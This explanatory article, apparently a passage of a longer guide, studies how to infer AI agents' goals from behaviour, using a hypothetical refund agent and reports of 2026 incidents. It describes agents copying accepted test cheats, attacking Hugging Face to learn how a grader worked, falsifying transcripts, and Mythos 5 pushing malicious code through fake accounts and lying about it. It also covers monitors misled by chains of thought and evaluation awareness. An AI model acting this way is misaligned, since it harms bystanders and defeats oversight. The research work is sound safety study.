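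Persistence may also have several causes at once. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. Internal documents showed that the company's main client was using its product for mass surveillance, and the model revealed such concerns to the investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling material reduced this to 35%, a much bigger effect than any other single change, but the rate approached zero only when they removed several possible reasons together. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect while stronger reasons were present, but lowered the rate once those were removed. So if the refund agent still grants credits after the shop clarifies its instructions, the original ambiguity may still have been one of the causes.

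### Aims taken over from other agents

An agent can also get its goal from another agent. In other experiments, Vaid put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code and whether the system had accepted it. When the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A fixed goal of passing the tests doesn't explain this by itself, because the agents rarely cheated when working alone on the same kind of problem.

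The agents may have copied the cheat in the record because it showed them a working method or because its acceptance signalled that cheating was allowed. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68% with the same code, so permission mattered. Most agents still copied, which suggests that the method mattered too. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

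In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating sometimes carried over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record the first time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

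If the refund agent works alongside others, the shop should test it on the same blocked ticket with different notes from a colleague. In one version the notes mention a credit that staff accepted, in another a credit that staff reversed, and in a third they don't mention credits. If the agent grants credits only after seeing an accepted one, it would look safe when tested alone. The fix would then be to change what agents can read about each other's work. An agent that has its own goal of closing tickets should grant credits in all three versions, provided it already knows that credits work.

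### Motive in the Hugging Face incident

Several of these causes may have contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the unauthorised message board joined the attack. OpenAI had asked each agent to break into a test program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible because that flaw didn't provide a way in.

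The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked, rather than to steal the answers. They had worked out how to produce the answer to any task within hours of setting up the board, more than a day before the attack. After reading the paper that introduced the benchmark, they believed that the grader would check how they had obtained their answers and disqualify them for cheating. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI hadn't implemented any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

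An analyst who knew that the agents wanted a passing score and how the grader really worked would have expected them to submit their answers and stop. To predict days of further effort, the analyst also had to know about their false belief. Similarly, if the refund agent wrongly believes that tickets reopen unless the customer confirms the outcome, it may send the same customer a dozen messages, which nobody would expect from the goal "this ticket is marked closed" alone.

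Many agents also took on aims that weren't in their original instructions. One agent issued about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack took part in it. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help with the shared research and were generally inclined to help their peers.

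Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. This seems inconsistent with a goal of passing their own tasks, although the agents that recruited them looked for volunteers with little budget left and told at least one that it had no score to lose. Training may also have contributed, since one researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate with others in certain cases.

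The investigators couldn't determine how much of the persistence came from training. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, but OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained the model, and the origins of the behaviour were outside the agreed scope of the investigation. The investigators couldn't run the model themselves, so they couldn't change one feature of the situation and see whether the behaviour changed. They also had no controlled comparison between agents given possible tasks and agents given impossible ones.

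Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, so the researchers warn that their account of the agents' reasoning may be too charitable. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The evidence that the agents weren't simply after the answers is stronger than the rest, because it doesn't depend only on what they wrote about their motives. The agents already had a way to produce the answers but kept working for days.

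## Checking what the agent says against what it does

The shop could also just ask the refund agent why it granted a credit, or read its chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before it acts or answers. Either would take much less work than running hundreds of test tickets. But the agent being checked writes both the explanation and the chain of thought, and several investigations in 2026 found that what a model writes can be a poor guide to what it does.

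On 30 July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, apparently because they believed the targets were simulated. The models had written this in their chains of thought. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 September, withdrew that explanation. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

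### An attack on a bystander

The UK AI Security Institute faced the same question after its own tests in July 2026. The tests measured how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks by having them retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and deliberately given them internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

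XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. After trying permitted methods and failing, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and used fake accounts to press for its approval. When an outsider warned that the code was malicious, the model called the code an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried again. It continued until it reached its output limit. The maintainer never approved the code, and the institute found no evidence of real harm.

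In its notes, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the organisers had invented them. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that the institute did not yet know in August when the agent had understood that its actions were real. If Mythos 5 really believed the maintainer was invented, it made the same kind of mistake as a refund agent that thinks the goodwill credit is an approved substitute, and telling it the truth should have stopped it.

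### Telling the model the truth

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words like "personas" with neutral ones. They then applied up to 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the test. These included statements that the account was older than the exercise, that the model was on the live public internet, and that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, as well as warnings of consequences for real people.

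The researchers used each edited summary in two ways. In some runs, the model resumed its task for up to 50 turns, while another program made up realistic responses to its actions so that nothing reached the internet. In other runs, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 edits, it went on to prepare or carry out an attack in all 25 runs.

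The answers and the actions came from separate runs, so different rates don't always prove that a model is inconsistent. A model that attacks in half of its runs and condemns the attack in half of its answers might attack only in the cases where it wouldn't condemn the attack. Mythos 5 attacked every time, so this can't explain its results. Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. But when the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answers and actions.

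A model that gives the right answer and then acts wrongly isn't necessarily lying, because a question can prompt a thought that the model would not have had while working. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training, which is meant to make it behave as its developers intend, may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. They couldn't check this because they didn't have details of the training.

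If the refund agent correctly answers that a goodwill credit can't replace an approved refund, that shows the shop that the agent knows the terms, but it is much weaker evidence of what the agent will do with the next outage ticket.

### Facts and orders

Järviniemi and colleagues then added an explicit order not to attack the maintainer and to undo anything the model had already done. With this order added to the 16 edits, Mythos 5 stopped in 22 of 25 runs. The model had ignored the edits' factual statement that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, but it mostly obeyed an order with nearly the same content. With so few runs, the true rate of attacks despite the order could be from about 3% to 31%, but the order clearly had a large effect.

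Anthropic's September experiments produced a similar pattern. In one incident, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, after being told that it had no internet access. Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to this plan and added technical signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without these signs. It abandoned the original route only when told outright, in a line of text, that the server was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

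In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it correctly took to be real. Adding a record that showed the business was years old made almost no difference. A banner prohibiting access cut the share of runs in which the model touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. The model's behaviour depended on whether it believed the attack was authorised, which an analyst would have missed by asking only whether it knew the company was real.

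The effect of an instruction also faded quickly. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three of its own turns came after the reminder. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model keeps doing something because it has already been doing it. In the institute's experiment, the order came at the very end of the summary, so the 22 out of 25 may show how well an order works when the model has just read it. The shop should therefore test an instruction about credits on the tenth tool call of a difficult ticket as well as on the first.

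### Bad reasons for continuing

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave reasons that made no sense. The most common, in 90% of its responses, was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. The model took this as a sign of a planted target, but many human programmers keep such a file. In 34% of responses, it argued that this route must be part of the challenge because the challenge had to be solvable, which assumes what it was trying to show. In 12%, it treated clocks showing 2026 as a sign of a fake world, although the year was 2026.

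Järviniemi and colleagues counted 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They think this is evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the model favours whatever conclusion would make it acceptable to continue. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and reviewers would rarely have judged an argument that the maintainer was real to be clearly invalid.

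Two other results are more convincing. Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications more often than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also became more confident for no good reason. When the researchers questioned it after every turn, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with its task. But another model judged that the new evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of the 25 runs, and toward a link in only one.

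Anthropic looked for the same bias by showing each tool result from the PyPI incident in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies took 79% of the results as signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for only about 1% of its actions during the incident. Some of this gap is reasonable, because the model in the incident had been told it was offline and the copies had not. That reason doesn't apply to the institute's experiment, where the edited summary said the internet was real.

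It is less clear whether Mythos 5 "knew better" in any stronger sense. When Anthropic described a question as a private note that no operator would read, the model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time instead of 13%. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the tool produced a sign that they were real. Such tools can produce false statements, and Anthropic treats this result as weak. But it fits with what Anthropic reports in the system card, the safety report published with the model, which is that when Mythos 5 acts recklessly, its internals indicate that it is aware of crossing a line.

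The September assessment found no evidence in Mythos 5's reasoning that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic called the model's treatment of the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty". These judgements are compatible because the first concerns the model's reasoning and the second concerns what it told the people it was attacking. The fake accounts were deceptive whatever the model believed, so an analyst can establish that kind of dishonesty from the record of its actions. Anthropic rated the two cases as similarly serious, according to XenoSpectrum.

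### Which goal fits the attacks

With 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs. An analyst who assumed only that the model was trying to complete its task would have predicted this, while one who expected it to act on its professed beliefs would have predicted that it would stop. Järviniemi and colleagues also think the motive was probably to complete assigned tasks, although they say this is difficult to analyse.

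Mythos 5 may have just been carrying on with the plan in front of it, which is a simpler explanation and fits those 25 runs just as well. One of the edits said that nothing in the test network used the maintainer's software, so the attack would not lead to the flag. A system that wanted the flag and believed this should have tried something else. But the summary still contained a ranked list of next steps, most of them parts of the attack, and a system that was only continuing the plan would have done what Mythos 5 did. The momentum effect also supports this explanation. Running the experiment again without the list would help to distinguish the two explanations.

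Some of Anthropic's other results are better explained by a goal, because the models changed their methods but kept pursuing the same outcome. Carrying on with a plan doesn't explain why Mythos 5 sometimes looked for a simulated place to upload its package once it knew that PyPI was real. Similarly, an unreleased Anthropic research model looked for the flag elsewhere after its target machine shut down, and broke into other people's systems. In replays with unambiguous evidence that those systems were real, it never attacked them but always began searching for simulated targets that might be valid.

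They pursued that outcome only under some conditions. The order not to attack stopped Mythos 5 in most runs. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, the model gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. In a fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an impossible task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and the model went on to break into a stranger's machine. The goal that best fits these cases is something like "finish the task unless somebody clearly calls it off or offers a way out".

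If the refund agent has a goal of this kind, a working handover tool and a clear statement that handing over counts as finishing the job will probably help more than another page explaining the refund terms. An order not to grant credits would not be enough on its own. If the agent ignored it as often as Mythos 5 ignored the order not to attack, the shop would still see about five improper credits in a month with 40 outage tickets.

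### One hundred scenarios

To find out whether the July attack was a freak event, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges and gave them to eight models. Each challenge began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge and, when it didn't, the reasons it gave in its chain of thought.

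| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
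| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score but probably not the same disposition. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it couldn't get an attack to work, or expected that it wouldn't, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. This may also be part of the reason why some more capable models attacked more than their predecessors, as Mythos 5 did compared with Opus 4.8. (The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low anyway, because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.)

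A shop that sees no improper credits has the same problem, because the agent may have issued none only because it found the credit tool switched off. Its chain of thought might reveal this, but the reasons it states there come from the same source as the bad arguments about the maintainer. A safer check is to switch the tool on in the test copy and see whether the agent starts issuing improper credits.

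### Evaluation awareness

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better in the 100 scenarios, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute differ about why. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped. In September it had some direct evidence for this, because adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. The institute says it can't rule out evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often.

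An agent that recognises tests can look safer in testing than it is in use. Suppose a new version of the refund agent recognises 80% of test tickets as tests, while the old version recognises only 2%. Both handle the tickets they recognise perfectly, but the new version grants improper credits on 25% of the others and the old version on 10%. Across all test tickets, the new version's rate of improper credits is 5% and the old version's is 9.8%, so the new version looks about twice as safe. On real tickets, if neither version suspects a test, the new version grants improper credits two and a half times as often as the old one.

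The shop can't correct for this just by discarding the runs in which the agent mentions a test. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers said the exercise was at least partly a test of alignment, although Mythos 5 had hardly mentioned this while working. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but Anthropic also says in its system card that Mythos 5 doesn't always put such awareness into words.

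A model that thinks nothing real is at stake may also behave worse than it would in real life. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which was true, so its 32% is hard to interpret. Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking incidents and found severely harmful actions in 82% of runs for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every one of those runs, the model had expressed a belief that the systems or the people were fake. The rates for the two newer models are far higher than in the institute's study, but Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, including creating a fake identity, and the program that ran its tests tried to provoke bad behaviour. Neither set of figures measures how often these models would attack anyone in ordinary use.

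Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This is sensible, because Mythos 5 said the same while attacking a real person, and OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal use of a model, where the work was real. But a rate measured in a simulation is still not a forecast of the rate in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that they studied only hacking challenges and relied heavily on chains of thought they could not verify.

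### Monitoring with and without the reasoning

Many developers use a second AI model to read an agent's transcripts and flag dangerous actions, but the agent's motivated reasoning can mislead this monitor too. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the chain of thought led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

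Removing the reasoning can also make the monitor miss harm. It caught the research model's break-in only because the model had identified the harm in its written reasoning, and it did not flag the actions alone. The shop could therefore run its monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and have a person check any ticket that either run flags. Without the reasoning, the monitor would see a $45 credit with no approval code and wouldn't see the agent's argument for it. The other run could catch a credit that looks ordinary in the log, such as one for a late parcel, when the agent has written that the parcel was on time.

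## Predicting behaviour in situations not yet seen

A monitor can flag an improper credit only once the agent has tried to issue it. The shop would rather know in advance what the agent will do, for instance before the shop switches the approval system off for a week to replace it. The log contains scattered outages but no such week. Researchers call this a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the situations in which people observed a system and those in which they use it. Unlike a list of past actions, an as-if goal implies something about every situation, so it can be used to predict behaviour after such a shift. However, several goals can fit the same log and imply different behaviour during the week without the approval system.

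### An agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known example, an agent trained to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. It started at the left of each level, had to dodge enemies and obstacles, and earned its reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

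In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded. An agent that gets stuck in the new situation has a capability failure instead, which is usually less dangerous because the agent accomplishes little.

"Move right" could equally be a rule or a goal. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues applied the method of Orseau and colleagues in a small grid. The method assigned a 99.99% probability of being an agent both to a system that found the target wherever it was and to one that navigated to where the target used to be. It assigned 7% to a system that had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere. Strong evidence for the agent model therefore does not guarantee that the system has the goal the analyst wrote down.

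Success rates can also hide the problem. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent still got the coin in 59% of the changed levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, mostly because the coin was often in its path.

In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find them anywhere. But this remedy only works if the designer knows which feature to vary. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent was rewarded for opening chests and needed a key for each. After training where keys were scarce, it went out of its way to collect every key where they were plentiful before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. A designer who had varied only the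 positions of the chests would have missed this.

### Regularities in what agents pursue

Behaviour after a shift is often less erratic than these examples suggest. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, some of them on one object and then another. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had not determined which object the agents should choose. The researchers fitted a single score to each object for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting.

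The preferences also depended in regular ways on the agents' training. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents kept some of their preference for the first object after training on the second. A simple model of how training shaped preferences, fitted only to agents with one stage of training, also predicted the preferences of agents with two. This is encouraging, but the mazes were only 8 squares by 8 and all the agents had the same kind of network. The researchers also knew exactly how they had trained each agent, information that a shop renting its agent from a vendor usually lacks.

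A language model's training can affect its behaviour in ways that ordinary tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful or hostile answers to a standard set of questions. But when the researchers changed the setting of an "I feel bored" prompt from a road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were harmful or hostile. In another experiment, they trained a model on harmless data mixed with 20% insecure computer code. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were bad, compared with 22.3% when the researchers told it to format its answers like code. These were small-scale experiments on models made to misbehave, but they show that a model can behave well in common situations and very differently in situations that share some feature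 with a forgotten part of its training.

### What an observer can rule out

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how well an agent's behaviour in one setting can be predicted, even in principle, from its behaviour in another, if the agent chooses whatever it expects to succeed best. The paper assumes that the agent acts as if it had a world model, which is a set of assumptions about what causes what. It makes no claim about how the agent works inside, so the world model is the belief half of an as-if goal.

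The main assumption is that the agent is grounded in its environment, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision there are correct. A grounded refund agent knows how often handing over a ticket succeeds and how often a goodwill credit does. But many world models can make the same predictions about the environment the agent knows and different predictions about a changed one.

A certain decision may still look worse than some alternative in every one of these models. The agent will then not take that decision, and Bellot and colleagues call the agent weakly predictable. If an observer can rule out every decision but one, the agent is strongly predictable. Weak predictability is often enough for safety, since the shop only needs to know that the agent won't bypass the approval check.

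Their first theorem gives the exact condition for a change that fixes some feature of the environment at a value z. Success is scored from 0 to 1, and c is whatever else the agent can see. For the cases observed under a decision d, write a for the share in which z and c both held, s for the average success in those cases, and m for the share in which z did not hold. The letters a*, s* and m* stand for the same quantities under a decision d*. The observer can rule out d* if and only if, for some other decision d,

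(s × a) / (a + m) > (s* × a* + m*) / (a* + m*)

The left side is the least success the agent could expect from d after the change, and the right side is the most it could expect from d*.

The formula becomes much simpler if the agent sees nothing else of relevance and z held in the same share p of cases under both decisions. In that case, s and s* are simply the success rates of the two decisions when z held. The smallest possible advantage of d over d*, in the agent's own estimation, is then

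p(s − s*) − (1 − p)

In the share p of cases, the agent has seen how the decisions compare under z. In the remaining 1 − p it hasn't, and as far as the observer knows, the agent may believe that d would always fail there and d* would always succeed. The observer can rule out d* only if d's total advantage over d* across all cases is still above zero.

### Two treatments

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. A blood pressure reading is 1 for 40% of patients and 0 for the rest. Among patients with a reading of 1, A always works and B works half the time. The system is about to treat people who also take another drug that sets their reading to 1.

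We cannot conclude that the system will choose A, because 60% of these patients would have had a reading of 0 without the other drug, and nobody has observed how such people respond when something forces their reading to 1. In one world model that fits all the data, A would now work for 80% of patients and B for 20%, so a system with that model would choose A. In another that also fits, A would work for 40% and B for 80%, so a system with that model would choose B.

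The smallest possible advantage of A over B is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) − 0.6, or −0.4. For B over A it is 0.4 × (0.5 − 1) − 0.6, or −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The data are still informative, because without them both figures would be −1.

### A week without approvals

The same calculation applies to the shop's plan to switch off the approval system. Success here means an auditor later finds that the ticket was settled under the refund terms. Suppose that in past outages, handing the ticket over succeeded 95% of the time and bypassing the check succeeded 20% of the time, since a credit given without approval is sometimes correct by luck, for instance when the parcel was in fact late. The calculation's result depends on how much of the agent's experience came from outages.

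| Share of observed tickets with approval down (illustrative) | Smallest possible advantage of handing over | Can the shop rule out bypassing? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.575 | Yes |
| 60% | +0.05 | Yes, barely |
| 50% | −0.125 | No |
| 5% | −0.91 | No |
| 0.4% | −0.99 | No |

With outages on 90% of tickets, the agent has seen nearly everything it needs, and no world model that fits the data makes bypassing look better. At 5%, the same excellent record rules out nothing. The last row shows the shop's actual rate, 40 outage tickets out of 10,000. To rule out bypassing, the shop would need outages on more than 57% of tickets, or more than 50% if handing over had always succeeded and bypassing had always failed. Collecting the log for another ten years wouldn't help, since the theorem already assumes unlimited data.

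So behaviour reveals least about how an agent will act when a rare condition becomes general. Safety questions are often about such conditions, such as what an agent will do when supervision stops, an attacker takes over an account, or the permitted route is closed. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) reports that agents rarely broke a rule because doing so helped with a task, and that making the forbidden shortcut more useful had more effect than raising the stakes. Blocking the honest route raised the rate of rule-breaking by 15.7 percentage points, according to *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026). An estimate based on a log in which that route was nearly always open would therefore be too low for the week without approvals.

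The theorem doesn't apply to the next ordinary outage if it resembles earlier ones. A grounded agent already knows that handing over works better in those, and will hand over. The planned week is more difficult because it includes kinds of tickets that may never have coincided with an outage. For example, the approval system may have failed only during sales, when most requests were simple.

If past outages had instead happened at random, say because of a faulty cable, the tickets they affected would be a fair sample of all tickets. An agent that understood this would expect handing over to beat bypassing by 0.75 in the planned week too, however rare past outages had been. Bellot and colleagues show more generally that the range of possible behaviour narrows if the observer and the agent both know something about the causes. Finding out why the approval system used to fail may therefore help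 the shop more than a longer log would.

A negative number does not mean that the agent will probably bypass the check. The bound covers every world model that fits the data, including one in which handing over always fails on ordinary tickets and credits always turn out to be right. Few analysts would give that model much weight. Bellot and colleagues list the lack of probabilities for the models as a possible limitation of their results. The choices of Brown and Young's agents were mostly predictable, which suggests that real systems don't usually behave like the worst case. An analyst can reasonably expect the agent to hand over and still be unable to certify that it will.

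### If the agent is less than ideal

Bellot and colleagues also work out what happens when their assumptions hold only roughly. If the medical system's beliefs can differ from the facts by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If an agent notices only differences in success above some threshold, the observer can rule something out only if the advantage exceeds that threshold. In the shop with outages on 90% of tickets, the prediction would still hold at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.6.

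Vagueness about the change itself makes the agent even harder to predict. If the agent learns only that something about the approval system will be different, the observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the data. Knowing how common the different conditions will be helps. When the medical system moves to a population in which, for unknown reasons, 90% of patients have a reading of 1, the bounds are −0.55 and −1. Telling the refund agent exactly what will be unavailable, and for how long, therefore also makes it easier to predict.

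Other assumptions are harder to relax. The mathematics leaves out feedback, but a week of handovers would lengthen the staff queue and make later handovers less successful. It also treats the agent as a competent optimiser. An agent may take a decision that the theorem rules out if it copies its own earlier actions or continues with a plan after learning that the plan can't work. An agent trained never to do certain things, regardless of the result, may also depart from the theorem's predictions, although this would often be desirable.

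### When the goal is unknown

The calculations so far also assume that the agent's goal matches what the auditor measures. Suppose instead that its goal is "this ticket is marked closed", and that bypassing always closes the ticket while handing over always leaves it open. With outages on 90% of tickets, the smallest possible advantage of bypassing is 0.9 × (1 − 0) − 0.1, or +0.8. The theorem now rules out handing over, which reverses the earlier prediction even though only the definition of success has changed.

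In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the CoinRun problem. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both throughout training. If the goals diverge badly in another environment, and the training method has no bias towards any of the agents that do perfectly in training, it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in that other environment. Real training methods do have biases, as with the agents that favoured shape over colour, but good results in training still can't show which goal the agent has learned.

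A slight error in the goal can be enough to prevent a prediction. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical system that pursues its own notion of health and agrees at least 90% of the time when the official measure counts a patient as healthy. The bounds then become −0.64 and −0.82. For the shop with outages on 90% of tickets, the corresponding bound is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 − 1, or −0.23, so the shop can no longer rule out bypassing. This version of the bound can never rise above zero, because it assumes only that the agent usually values what the shop counts as success. The agent may also value what the shop counts as failure, as an agent that wants tickets closed does.

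The shop can fix this if it also knows that the agent sees success in at most 10% of the outcomes that the auditor fails. The smallest possible advantage of handing over then goes back up to about +0.42. The shop can get that 10% figure from test tickets on which the two ideas of success conflict. Friedl and colleagues point out that the method covers only substitute goals that stay correlated with the real one after the change. For example, "reach the end" stopped being a good substitute for "get the coin" as soon as the coin moved.

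Economists have a similar problem when they infer what people want from what they choose. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simple way to construct different goals that fit the same behaviour, by giving each situation a bonus that the agent gains on entering and loses on leaving. The bonuses cancel out over time, so the best actions stay the same. But if actions start to lead to different situations, bonuses worked out for the old environment no longer cancel, and two goals that used to produce the same behaviour can produce different behaviour.

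### Narrowing the range

Observing the agent in a second environment can help a great deal. The same survey cites a proof that two environments are enough to identify a goal, apart from a constant that doesn't affect choices, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. But the proof only applies if the observer knows what the agent believes about those effects. An observer who knows the goal can instead infer the beliefs. For example, researchers have worked out what professional tennis players believe about where to aim their serves, on the safe assumption that they want to win. Levine describes a theorem of this kind by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. If an agent with a known goal responds almost perfectly to every small change in its environment, an observer can use its behaviour to approximately reconstruct the causes and effects that matter to that goal.

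A related method in *General agents contain world models* (2025) is of limited use for finding the agent's mistakes, because it recovers how the environment works, to within some error, and not the agent's own picture of it. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that observing a policy isn't enough to identify every part of a world model, and that the difficulty often lies in rare transitions.

Experiments don't have to cover every combination of conditions. Bellot and colleagues prove that an agent is more predictable when it is grounded in several environments. Suppose the shop worries about a week with no approval system and no supervisor reviewing tickets. In its log, approval was down for 0.4% of tickets. If 80% of tickets went unreviewed and the two conditions are unrelated, both held for about 0.3%. With the same success rates as before, the smallest possible advantage of handing over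 is −0.99. If the shop switches approval off for every ticket in its test copy, and 80% of those go unreviewed, the smallest possible advantage rises to 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.2, or +0.4. That rules out bypassing, although the shop has never removed the supervisor on purpose. The agent's beliefs must also be correct in the test copy, which is more plausible if it has trained there or has read about the results.

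Extrapolation works better for rare failures in familiar conditions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each of a few hundred test prompts was to produce a harmful answer, then used the riskiest ones to forecast the worst case among many more. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. This is much better than counting failures, which, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes, loses resolution when events are very rare. But Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution, so the shop could use their method to estimate its worst ordinary ticket in a year, but not to predict the week without approvals.

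Asking the agent what it would do is unlikely to add much. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did.

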